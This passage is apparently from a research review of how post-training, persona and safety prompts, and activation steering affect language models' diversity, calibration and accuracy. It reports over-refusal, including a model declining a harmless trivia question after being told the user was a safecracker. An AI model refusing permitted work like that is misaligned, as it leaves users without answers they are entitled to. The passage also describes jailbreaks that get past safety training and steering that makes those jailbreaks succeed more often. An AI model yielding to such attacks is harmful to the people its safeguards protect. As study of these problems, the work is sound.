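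The size of the loss also depends on the model family. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports how often ten answers to the same question all had the same meaning. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned model. The rate was 5.5% for the tuned Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for the tuned Mistral-7B.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between sixteen outputs. The ordinary assistant version kept 34% of the base model's variety, and a reasoning version kept 38%. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning, without earlier tuning on example replies, kept 93%, but their accuracy on GSM8K was only 50% to 61%, compared with 80% for the assistant version and 93% for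 the reasoning version.

Some of this loss of variety comes from removing errors. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the drop remained, so nearly all the lost variety was in wrong answers. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on the formal instructions of IFEval. This correction is impossible for stories and opinions, which have no answer key. On a creative writing task, post-training cut variety by 63%, yet a judge model chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

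### Calibration

Pre-training encourages good calibration because the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the argument from single tokens to the meanings of whole answers. It predicts that a base model will be calibrated on familiar kinds of questions if the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. The theory neither predicts nor rules out good calibration after reinforcement learning.

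*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt described a task and gave some examples, often one person's earlier judgements, and the model had to predict the next one. For Gemma and Qwen, the tuned version was worse calibrated in all ten comparisons. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to a survey on values, the base model was right 42.1% of the time and the tuned one 40.4%. The tuned model was wrong about as often but with far more confidence, so its loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base model.

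Post-training also made the models harder to steer with examples. It significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on tasks of this kind and raised it in only 7. On eight datasets of general capability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The weakness therefore seems specific to tasks where the prompt has to override the model's default predictions. This is good evidence that a base model with examples can be better than its tuned version at adapting to a particular person. But the prompts gave the base model a prediction task, not the role of an assistant.

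An older study, *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023), also tested base models without examples in the prompt. Adding example questions generally improved the base models' calibration, while the tuned models' calibration changed little or worsened. The examples again showed the format of a test, not how an assistant should behave.

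### Base models with an aligning prompt

A direct test must compare the base model alone, the same model with an aligning prompt, and the tuned version. Lake and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B, using URIAL as the prompt. They sampled five replies to each of 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests. They measured the similarity of two replies by dividing the number of word stems they share by the number that occur in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

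| Questions | Measure | Base | Base with URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Similarity of replies | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Controversial | Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Controversial | Average length | 37 | 203 | 412 |
| Open-ended | Similarity of replies | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Open-ended | Helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 |
| Open-ended | Average length | 149 | 261 | 552 |

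With URIAL, the base model achieved about 70% of the helpfulness gain from tuning on both sets of questions. On the controversial questions, similarity rose only about a third as much as it did with tuning, which is a favourable trade-off. On the open-ended requests, it rose more than half as much. Part of the remaining difference may be due to length, since longer replies have more chances to share words.

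URIAL also changed the opinions in the replies in the same direction as tuning. The base model mostly answered the controversial questions with a plain yes or no, and its answers varied between samples. The tuned model usually presented both sides, and its answers were consistent across samples. URIAL also made the base model's answers more consistent.

The lost variety may not have been very useful on these questions. Lake and colleagues found that when the base model's replies contained information missing from the tuned model's reply, it came mostly from unhelpful replies. One long reply from the tuned model often covered what the base model had spread over several. This argument is weaker for poems and games, where one long answer can't replace several different ones.

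Another experiment suggests why an aligning prompt would reduce variety. Yang, Li and Holtzman let the Llama-3-70B base model write most of a reply, but had a small tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supply one word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. The words came from a second model rather than a prompt, but URIAL's examples elicit the same kind of opening words, so the examples probably have a similar effect.

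Chen and colleagues report a three-way comparison on GSM8K, and Huang and colleagues report one on IFEval. In both, the prompted base model scored well below the tuned one. But post-training strengthens mathematics and instruction following, so these scores can't show whether a prompt preserves abilities that post-training weakens.

Nobody appears to have tested a base model under URIAL or a similar prompt on West and Potts's games or on calibration. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged but could still weaken these abilities, because they depend on output probabilities, which a prompt changes. Three polished example answers in the prompt could easily make a base model's poems more pleasant and less original.

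### What post-training adds

Much of the gain from post-training is in reliability. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the base model and every model trained from it solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems at least once in sixteen attempts. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and the reasoning version 93%. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by about 24 points and the reasoning version's by only 0.4. A developer can therefore use the variety in a base model's answers to improve accuracy, but this takes sixteen times the computation and is still less accurate than a single attempt by the reasoning version.

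Conservative sampling helps on MMLU, as it did on MT-Bench. Yang, Li and Holtzman gave Llama-3-70B five worked examples and tested it on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. With fairly conservative sampling, the base model scored 78.0 and the tuned model 78.5. With unrestricted sampling, the base model fell to 63.5 and the tuned model to 75.9.

Some alignment training causes no measurable loss of ability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with data meant to instil beneficial traits. The resulting model scored 76.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. A model trained with the same computing power but without the added data scored 71.5% and 23.4%. Both runs used reinforcement learning, so the comparison isolates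 the effect of the alignment data and doesn't measure how reinforcement learning as a whole changed the base model.

Developers can also design training to protect variety and calibration. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on many tasks with a range of valid answers, such as predicting different people's opinions. On new multiple-choice tasks, these models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Springer and colleagues added short notes on content to the pre-training documents, then kept post-training from changing how the model generates such notes. On the story test, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter tuned model and its base. The method requires control over pre-training, which few developers have.

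### Recovering variety with a prompt

A prompt can also restore some variety to a post-trained model's replies. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) traces part of the loss of variety to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate replies to favour familiar text. A model trained on their ratings learns to give the most typical reply. The paper's remedy is to prompt the model for a probability distribution over replies, such as five jokes with a probability for each, instead of a single joke.

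The probabilities in verbalized sampling may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 50 answers, the plain request covered 88.6% of the possible answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 89.8% for GPT-4o. Adding probabilities to that request changed coverage to 89.8% and 84.3%. The original verbalized sampling system prompt covered only 79.2% and 68.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from requesting several answers at once, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

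Getting varied answers from a tuned model isn't the same as recovering the base model's distribution. Springer and colleagues prompted tuned models to brainstorm first or to write several stories in one context, but the stories were still less varied than the base models'. When West and Potts requested ten random numbers at a time, the tuned models' numbers became much more even overall, and at 70B three of the four tuned versions were more even than the base model. But the tuned models' sequences most often contained no repeats, whereas truly random sequences of that length usually contain some, as the base models' did. Varied lists are enough for brainstorming, but not for a game in which each move has to be unpredictable.

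The format of the prompt also affects how varied the output is. In *The Price of Format* (2025), tuned models generally produced more varied output without the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Wang and colleagues switched between the base and tuned models during generation, for example using the tuned model for punctuation and function words and the base model where many continuations were plausible. Their best version improved a joint measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that needed no training. Their method requires access to both models, and companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial models.

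## Do instructions about persona or values make a trained model less accurate?

Instructions about persona or values sometimes make a trained model less accurate. In open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, expert personas lowered MMLU scores by between one point and more than twenty. Safety instructions mainly make models more likely to refuse, and do little to help them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Some short instructions don't measurably reduce accuracy. Tests on frontier models cover constraints and refusals, but nobody appears to have repeated the full persona experiment on these models.

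### Expert personas

Developers often begin a system prompt with a line such as "You are a mathematician", hoping for better answers. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested this on six models. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, along with Mixtral-8x7B and two small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Eight of the twelve personas were experts matched to the categories of MT-Bench, such as a software engineer for coding. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label of about 5 tokens to a description of about 150.

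Long expert personas raised scores on MT-Bench's ten-point scale by 0.65 for extracting information, 0.60 for science and engineering and 0.40 for reasoning. They also helped with writing and role-play, but lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. The long safety monitor persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The short version raised it by about half as much.

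Longer personas therefore lowered MMLU accuracy more, but most of the loss came from having a persona at all. About the first five tokens reduced accuracy by 3.6 points, and the rest of the description reduced it by another 1.7.

These headline figures probably describe Qwen2.5-7B alone, because the MMLU baseline and several of the changes match that model's separate results. The next table compares five of the models with and without expert personas. The refusal rates are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

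| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, expert | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
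| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MMLU is large enough that chance can't explain these losses. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, and Qwen's coding scores of 7.40 and 6.75 have margins of 0.58 and 1.0, so the difference between them could easily be noise. Coding, mathematics and humanities scores fell in all three instruction-tuned models, which is better evidence of a real loss.

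### Lost knowledge or a disturbed format?

Hu and colleagues attribute a model's factual knowledge to pre-training and its tone, format and refusals to post-training, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which strengthens behaviours learned in post-training but interferes with recall of facts. In support of this, Llama, which they regard as the model most optimised for system prompts, had both the largest loss on MMLU and the largest gain in refusals.

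Other results fit this account less well. Mistral's scores fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play, where the account predicts gains. When asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral gave the correct answer, 35/36, without a persona. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. This looks more like a reasoning error than a failure to recall a fact.

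Llama's MMLU result also suggests a problem other than recall. With the helpful-assistant persona, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences, which is worse than guessing, but only from 74.2% to 68.0% in the miscellaneous category. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a persona could lower the score by making the model favour one letter, even if the model would have written out the right answer. It is therefore uncertain how much of the loss users would notice.

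The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better in reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, whether or not it matched the task. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra context, which seems to prompt the kind of reasoning these models learned in distillation. Distillation had also erased their safety training, and no persona restored it.

### Using the persona only where it helps

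Hu and colleagues propose a remedy, PRISM, that applies a persona's effects only to questions that benefit from them. The model first writes questions suited to each persona and answers them with and without the persona. It then compares each pair of answers in both orders. The persona answers that win both times are used to train an adapter, a small set of added weights that imitates the persona when it is not in the prompt. A gate is trained to switch the adapter on or off based on each new question.

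An earlier version, in which the model scored each answer separately, shows why the answers are compared in both orders. In 68 of 100 cases, Mistral gave higher scores to the answers it wrote as a mathematician, although the persona had lowered its MT-Bench mathematics score by almost three points. A developer who judges a persona by how thorough the replies look could make the same mistake.

With PRISM, Qwen kept its MMLU score of 71.7% and improved from 7.56 to 7.76 on MT-Bench. Its refusal rate rose to 63.7%, an increase about half as large as the prompt produced. Llama's refusal rate didn't rise. The gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of harmful requests, so it roughly learned the distinction the researchers had drawn. But PRISM is a form of training, so it lacks the main convenience of a prompt.

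### Training models to tolerate personas

Post-training also affects how much a persona matters. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave models sixteen personas, including scientific experts, education levels and character traits. They measured stability by dividing accuracy under the worst persona by accuracy under the best. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy ranged only from 81.1% to 84.9%. On MATH500, a harder mathematics test, it ranged from 28.6% to 46.0%, a stability of 0.62.

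Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards correct final answers, reduced this sensitivity a little. After RLVR on GSM8K problems, accuracy under the worst persona on MATH500 rose to 34.0%. But the model's score for staying in character on PersonaGym, a role-play test, fell from 3.19 to 3.06. Oh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in released models. When Qwen3-32B, which had RLVR in its post-training, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B both played a kindergartener solving mathematics problems, a judge model rated Llama more childlike in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen in 33.0%.

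Some of the change in a model's accuracy under a persona may be faithful role-play, since a model convincingly playing a kindergartener should fail at competition mathematics. The difficulty is getting a model to stay in character only when the user wants that, and to solve the problem otherwise.

PerMix-RLVR adds a random persona to the prompt of each training problem. Let μ be the original model's chance of solving a problem under some persona, and let β be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the idealised theory, the trained model's accuracy under that persona is

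accuracy = e^(1/β) · μ / (e^(1/β) · μ + 1 − μ)

If e^(1/β) is 10, for example, personas with initial accuracies of 30% and 50% reach about 81% and 91%. The weaker persona gains more, so the ratio of their accuracies rises from 0.60 to 0.89. In practice, the method raised worst-case accuracy on MATH500 to 41.0%, while best-case accuracy was 48.6%, and improved the PersonaGym score to 3.41. On easy coding problems, stability rose only from 0.74 to 0.77, so tolerance learned on mathematics carried over only weakly.

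### Many instructions at once

A system prompt usually contains more than a persona. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether constraints harm a model's performance even when its answers already satisfy them. The researchers took problems a model had solved, derived five constraints from each correct answer (on length, keywords, style, method and structure), and gave the model the same problems again with those constraints added.

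Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the problems on average across mathematics, code and questions that require several facts. Most of the models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 70% and 82%. GPT-4.1 mini solved 94.3% of the mathematics problems but only 50.8% of the coding problems.

These figures somewhat overstate the harm. The test includes only problems that the model got right the first time, so changing the prompt can lower the score but not raise it. When the researchers paraphrased the mathematics problems to the same length as the constrained prompts, six models lost an average of 5.4 points, compared with 10.6 for the constraints. Some failures were also formatting errors, such as a missing unit, in otherwise correct solutions. Still, the constraints lowered scores about twice as much as the longer wording did, and telling the model to put correctness first didn't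 eliminate the loss.

As Qi and colleagues raised the number of required keywords from 1 to 16, most of the loss in accuracy came with the first five. The models included the keywords more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems. A developer who checks only whether a model obeys the prompt would miss the loss in accuracy.

With much longer lists, models follow the instructions themselves less reliably. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that satisfied all of them, regardless of the list's format or whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. A model could fail this test while following most of the rules, because one that independently followed each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all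 80 in fewer than 2% of replies. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) measures similar declines in GPT-4o mini, with separate effects for the number of rules and the length of the text. Neither study shows that the models lost knowledge.

### Over-refusal

The safety tests that Hu and colleagues used contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) also included harmless requests. It tested 13 models using 72 system prompts with priorities such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification.

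They borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to report it. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion to its position on a standard normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

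A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusal, and it was lower with the latter in all 13 models. Differences in d′ between prompt types were small and inconsistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also made the models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably improve d′.

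The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these three answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, too few to estimate a small rise in over-refusal. So an increase in refusals like the one Hu and colleagues obtained could come largely from greater caution.

A safety instruction can make a model safer without increasing over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a system prompt that asked models to consider the potential harm of combined information before responding. The prompt made all three models tested safer, but its effect on harmless requests varied. GPT-4.1's rate of complete refusal on sensitive but harmless questions fell from 3.3% to 1.7%.

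### Irrelevant details about the user

Text in the context can lower accuracy even if it contains no instruction. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models by putting a description of the user before factual questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. With descriptions unrelated to the question, Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.0% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. The newer Sonnet 3.5 barely changed on TriviaQA, but fell from 53.2% to 44.1% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 lost three to four points on PubMedQA. None of the six models changed significantly on GPQA.

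Many of the errors were refusals or claims of ignorance. One model correctly answered "Greece" when asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli. When told that the user was a skilled safecracker, it declined to answer the same question and warned about illegal activity instead. The model failed to ignore irrelevant context, which shows how easily recall can be disrupted but not how much an alignment instruction reduces accuracy.

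The effect doesn't extend to every kind of error. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, descriptions of users' personalities and backgrounds. The descriptions made the models give way more readily in debates, but didn't systematically make them more sycophantic on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

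### Why some instructions cost nothing

Akpinar and colleagues also tried a short system prompt that described the model as an objective question-answering assistant and asked for accurate, clear and concise responses. On SimpleQA, another factual test, unrelated user details changed Sonnet 3.5's accuracy by 22.1% in relative terms without this prompt and by 0.3% with it. The prompt did no significant harm elsewhere. Work on activation steering also found that simple prompting left MMLU accuracy unchanged.

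Familiarity is a plausible explanation for why these prompts were harmless when a five-token persona was not. Length alone can't explain the difference, because Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as a helpful assistant, is also a short persona. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen scored 71.7% on MMLU with this prompt and 71.3% with an empty one. Llama scored 68.4% with its default prompt and 64.0% without it. If much of a model's post-training used its default prompt, replacing that prompt with an expert persona both adds an instruction and removes a familiar one.

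The effect also depends on the task. A request for accuracy matches what a factual test measures, whereas a persona or a required keyword gives the model a second goal. Personas also affected accuracy far more on MATH500 than on GSM8K, which suggests that a prompt reduces accuracy most when the task is near the limit of the model's ability.

Newer and larger models generally lose less accuracy, as the comparisons of Sonnet 3 with Sonnet 3.5 and of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the smaller open models suggest. A loss of 22 points, like Llama's on MMLU, is therefore unlikely in a current frontier model. A loss of a few points on hard problems is still quite plausible, particularly when the system prompt contains many constraints.

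## What does steering a model's activations do to its general capability?

Activation steering can leave a model's general capability almost intact or reduce its answers to guesses. The outcome depends mainly on how strong the steering is and which tokens it affects. In one comparison, a commercial steering tool lowered the MMLU scores of two Llama models by 12 and 18 points, while instructions to behave in the same ways lowered neither score. Steering only some tokens can reduce capability much less. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most of them with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

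### How a steering vector works

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it, number by number. Steering adds one more list of numbers in the same way, usually at a single layer.

An early method, *activation addition*, made the term by contrasting the model's activations on a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over many pairs instead. To make a vector for sycophancy, a developer might pair each question with a flattering answer and a candid one. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives the formula for N pairs as

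v = (1/N) Σ ( hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ )

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation at the answer that shows the trait, and hᵢ⁻ is the one at the answer that doesn't. The vector v is the mean activation with the trait minus the mean without it. Both answers follow the same question, so the question's topic largely cancels out. While the model writes, the program replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Vectors for character traits are often called persona vectors.

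The same α can be mild in one layer and extreme in another, because the typical size of activations varies between layers and models. Raj therefore also measures the length of the added term relative to r, the average length of an unsteered activation:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

If the steering vector is at right angles to an activation of average length, adding it with η at 0.5 turns the activation by about 27 degrees, and with η at 2, by about 63 degrees. The later layers were trained only on what the earlier layers normally produce, so there is little reason to expect sensible output from an activation far outside that range. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports malformed tokens and stray characters after steering, and suggests that such unusual activations are the cause. The text partly recovered at later positions.

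Weak steering can also do harm, because the directions that represent different features overlap. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines collateral damage as the average squared change along the directions f of all the features that the developer didn't mean to alter. For simple addition, this gives

damage = α² · E[ (f · v)² ]

so doubling the strength quadruples the damage. The formula measures internal change, and only some of that change will affect any given task.

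Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. In feature steering, the developer raises or lowers the values of chosen features.

### A steering tool compared with a plain instruction

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a feature steering tool from Goodfire. The developer types a description of the desired behaviour. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and returns a short list with the value to set for each. Auto Steer therefore needs the behaviour described in words, unlike a vector made from the developer's own examples.

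The study covered fourteen behaviours. Ten were ordinary styles, such as funny, concise or empathetic, and four were more relevant to safety, such as authoritative or misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and reasoned in writing before choosing an option. They answered with the question alone, with an added instruction, with Auto Steer, and with both the instruction and Auto Steer, giving 9,576 replies per model. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply's coherence from 1 to 5. It also scored how well the reply showed the behaviour, using criteria it had written.

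| Model | Measure | Question alone | Instruction | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 8B | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 70B | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 70B | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

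The instruction alone did not reduce accuracy or coherence, but Auto Steer greatly reduced both. Adding the instruction to Auto Steer recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between behaviours. Answers to exam questions are usually professional and diplomatic already, so steering towards those styles had little to change. With Auto Steer, the 8B model still scored 60.8% when steered to be concise or diplomatic and 61.4% when steered to be persuasive. It scored only 33.3% when steered to be emotional, 32.2% for humorous, and 24.7% for educational and accessible, which is no better than guessing. The 70B model lost less on most behaviours, but its accuracy fell to 36.3% when steered to be motivational.

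Sprejer and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the steering mechanism, because instructions to behave in the same ways caused no drop. This is plausible, but the instructions also changed behaviour much less. They raised the average behaviour score by 0.20 points for the 8B model and 0.02 for the 70B model, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for Auto Steer. A prompt strong enough to make the models as funny or emotional as steering did might also have lowered accuracy. The results show that the tool's default setting reduces accuracy, but not how much accuracy would fall if steering changed behaviour only as much as the prompts did.

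It is also unclear how much of the loss came from worse reasoning. Replies with a coherence score near 1 were correct 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for replies with a score of 5. But the researchers counted a reply as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and most such replies were incoherent. Sometimes the model may have been able to solve the problem but unable to state the answer properly.

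The study tested one product at one strength, on one benchmark and one model family. The coherence and behaviour scores, unlike the accuracy figures, depend on the judge, and the researchers didn't check those scores against human ratings.

### How the loss depends on strength

A study that varies the steering strength can find settings that do little harm to general capability. In 2024, Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. For all 29, steering factors between −5 and 5 had no significant effect on MMLU accuracy. This scale is specific to the experiment, so the numbers don't carry over to other models. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering reduced Claude's social bias in some cases but also lowered its performance, and describes similar observations from steering refusal.

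For each behaviour, Raj's method picks the steering strength that changes the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three tests by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 points. The tests are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). Raj applied the method to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

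When the allowed loss was 1 point, only 37.5% of the settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5. The 1-point figure is low partly because of a statistical effect. A setting passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in score was within the limit. If steering changed 5% of the answers on a test of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the lower end would be about 1.1 points below zero, and the setting would fail without any real loss. The 3-point result is more informative, and suggests that a developer who tunes the strength carefully can often steer a small model while losing less than three points on multiple-choice tests.

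Some settings that passed all three tests still reduced abilities that Raj had not checked when choosing the steering strength, and the change in behaviour carried over unevenly to free writing. The format of the tests may also help explain why Raj found smaller losses than Sprejer and colleagues did. Raj's models only had to choose among given options, whereas Sprejer and colleagues' models had to write a chain of reasoning while being steered, so a mistake at any token could affect everything after it.

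### Side effects on other behaviours

A steered model's behaviour may change in ways the developer didn't intend, even if its test scores hold steady. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) applied five steering methods to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to make them produce harmful content, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured what else changed. Accuracy on reasoning and factual questions changed relatively little. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and the tendency to claim human traits, changed more, and the three targets also affected one another.

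The effect on reasoning was small partly because the standard set-up excluded any vector that changed the model's output probabilities too much on ordinary requests. Without this check, steering was often slightly more effective but had more side effects. The tests of social behaviour had only 110 prompts each, so a shift of a few points could be due to chance.

Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* distinguishes three ways steering can be specific to its target. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it keeps those related behaviours even when someone tries to break them.

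They tested these with steering meant to reduce over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A well-aimed vector should make the model answer such questions but still refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. They compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Most methods made the models answer more of the harmless questions, and the models still refused most plainly harmful ones. But when the researchers put a jailbreak (text designed to get around safety training) before the harmful requests, steering made every model less safe. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 55% of these requests. Steering lowered that share by 19 to 30 percentage points. The activations suggest this happens because a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. The request's activations then lie near those of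 harmless requests, where the vector pushes the model to comply.

Steering with a vector trained to make compliant answers more likely lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. This was the only statistically significant loss on MMLU or GSM8K for any method or model tested. The lack of other significant losses is weak evidence that the other methods were harmless, because each test had only 500 questions. Two methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy by 7 and 8 points, and neither drop was significant.

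*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also found that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA by less than 5%, but that it made jailbreaks more successful. A developer who tests a steered model only on knowledge would probably miss the more serious damage.

### Steering only some inputs or tokens

Simply adding a steering vector changes every token in every reply, including those that already show the desired behaviour or have nothing to do with it. Conditional activation steering (CAST) limits this by comparing each prompt's activations with a vector that represents the relevant kind of request, and steering only if the two are similar enough. In Siu and colleagues' tests, most of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and side effects came from adding this condition. It often reduced side effects considerably while making steering only slightly less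 effective.

AlphaSteer, a method for strengthening refusal, makes the decision gradual. As *PatchBench* (2026) explains, it replaces the fixed vector with one computed from the prompt's activation h:

s = Δh

The matrix Δ is learned so that the result is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector for malicious ones.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, set the strength separately for each token. In each layer, a simple classifier estimates how much a token's activation t resembles those from undesired text, as a number g between 0 and 1. If T(t) is the activation after ordinary steering, the model continues with

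t′ = (1 − g) · t + g · T(t)

To reduce toxic language, the researchers trained the classifier on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They compared the methods, each at the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% or raising perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5%. Under these limits, CAA lowered Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the classifier lowered it to 9.8%. MMLU accuracy was almost the same with the classifier (73.0%) as without it (73.1%), compared with 74.2% for the unsteered model.

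No conditional method was best in every case. CAST lowered Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity to 11.1% with no loss on MMLU, but it only lowered Gemma 2 2B's from 18.5% to 14.1%, while CAA with the classifier reached 3.5% on that model.

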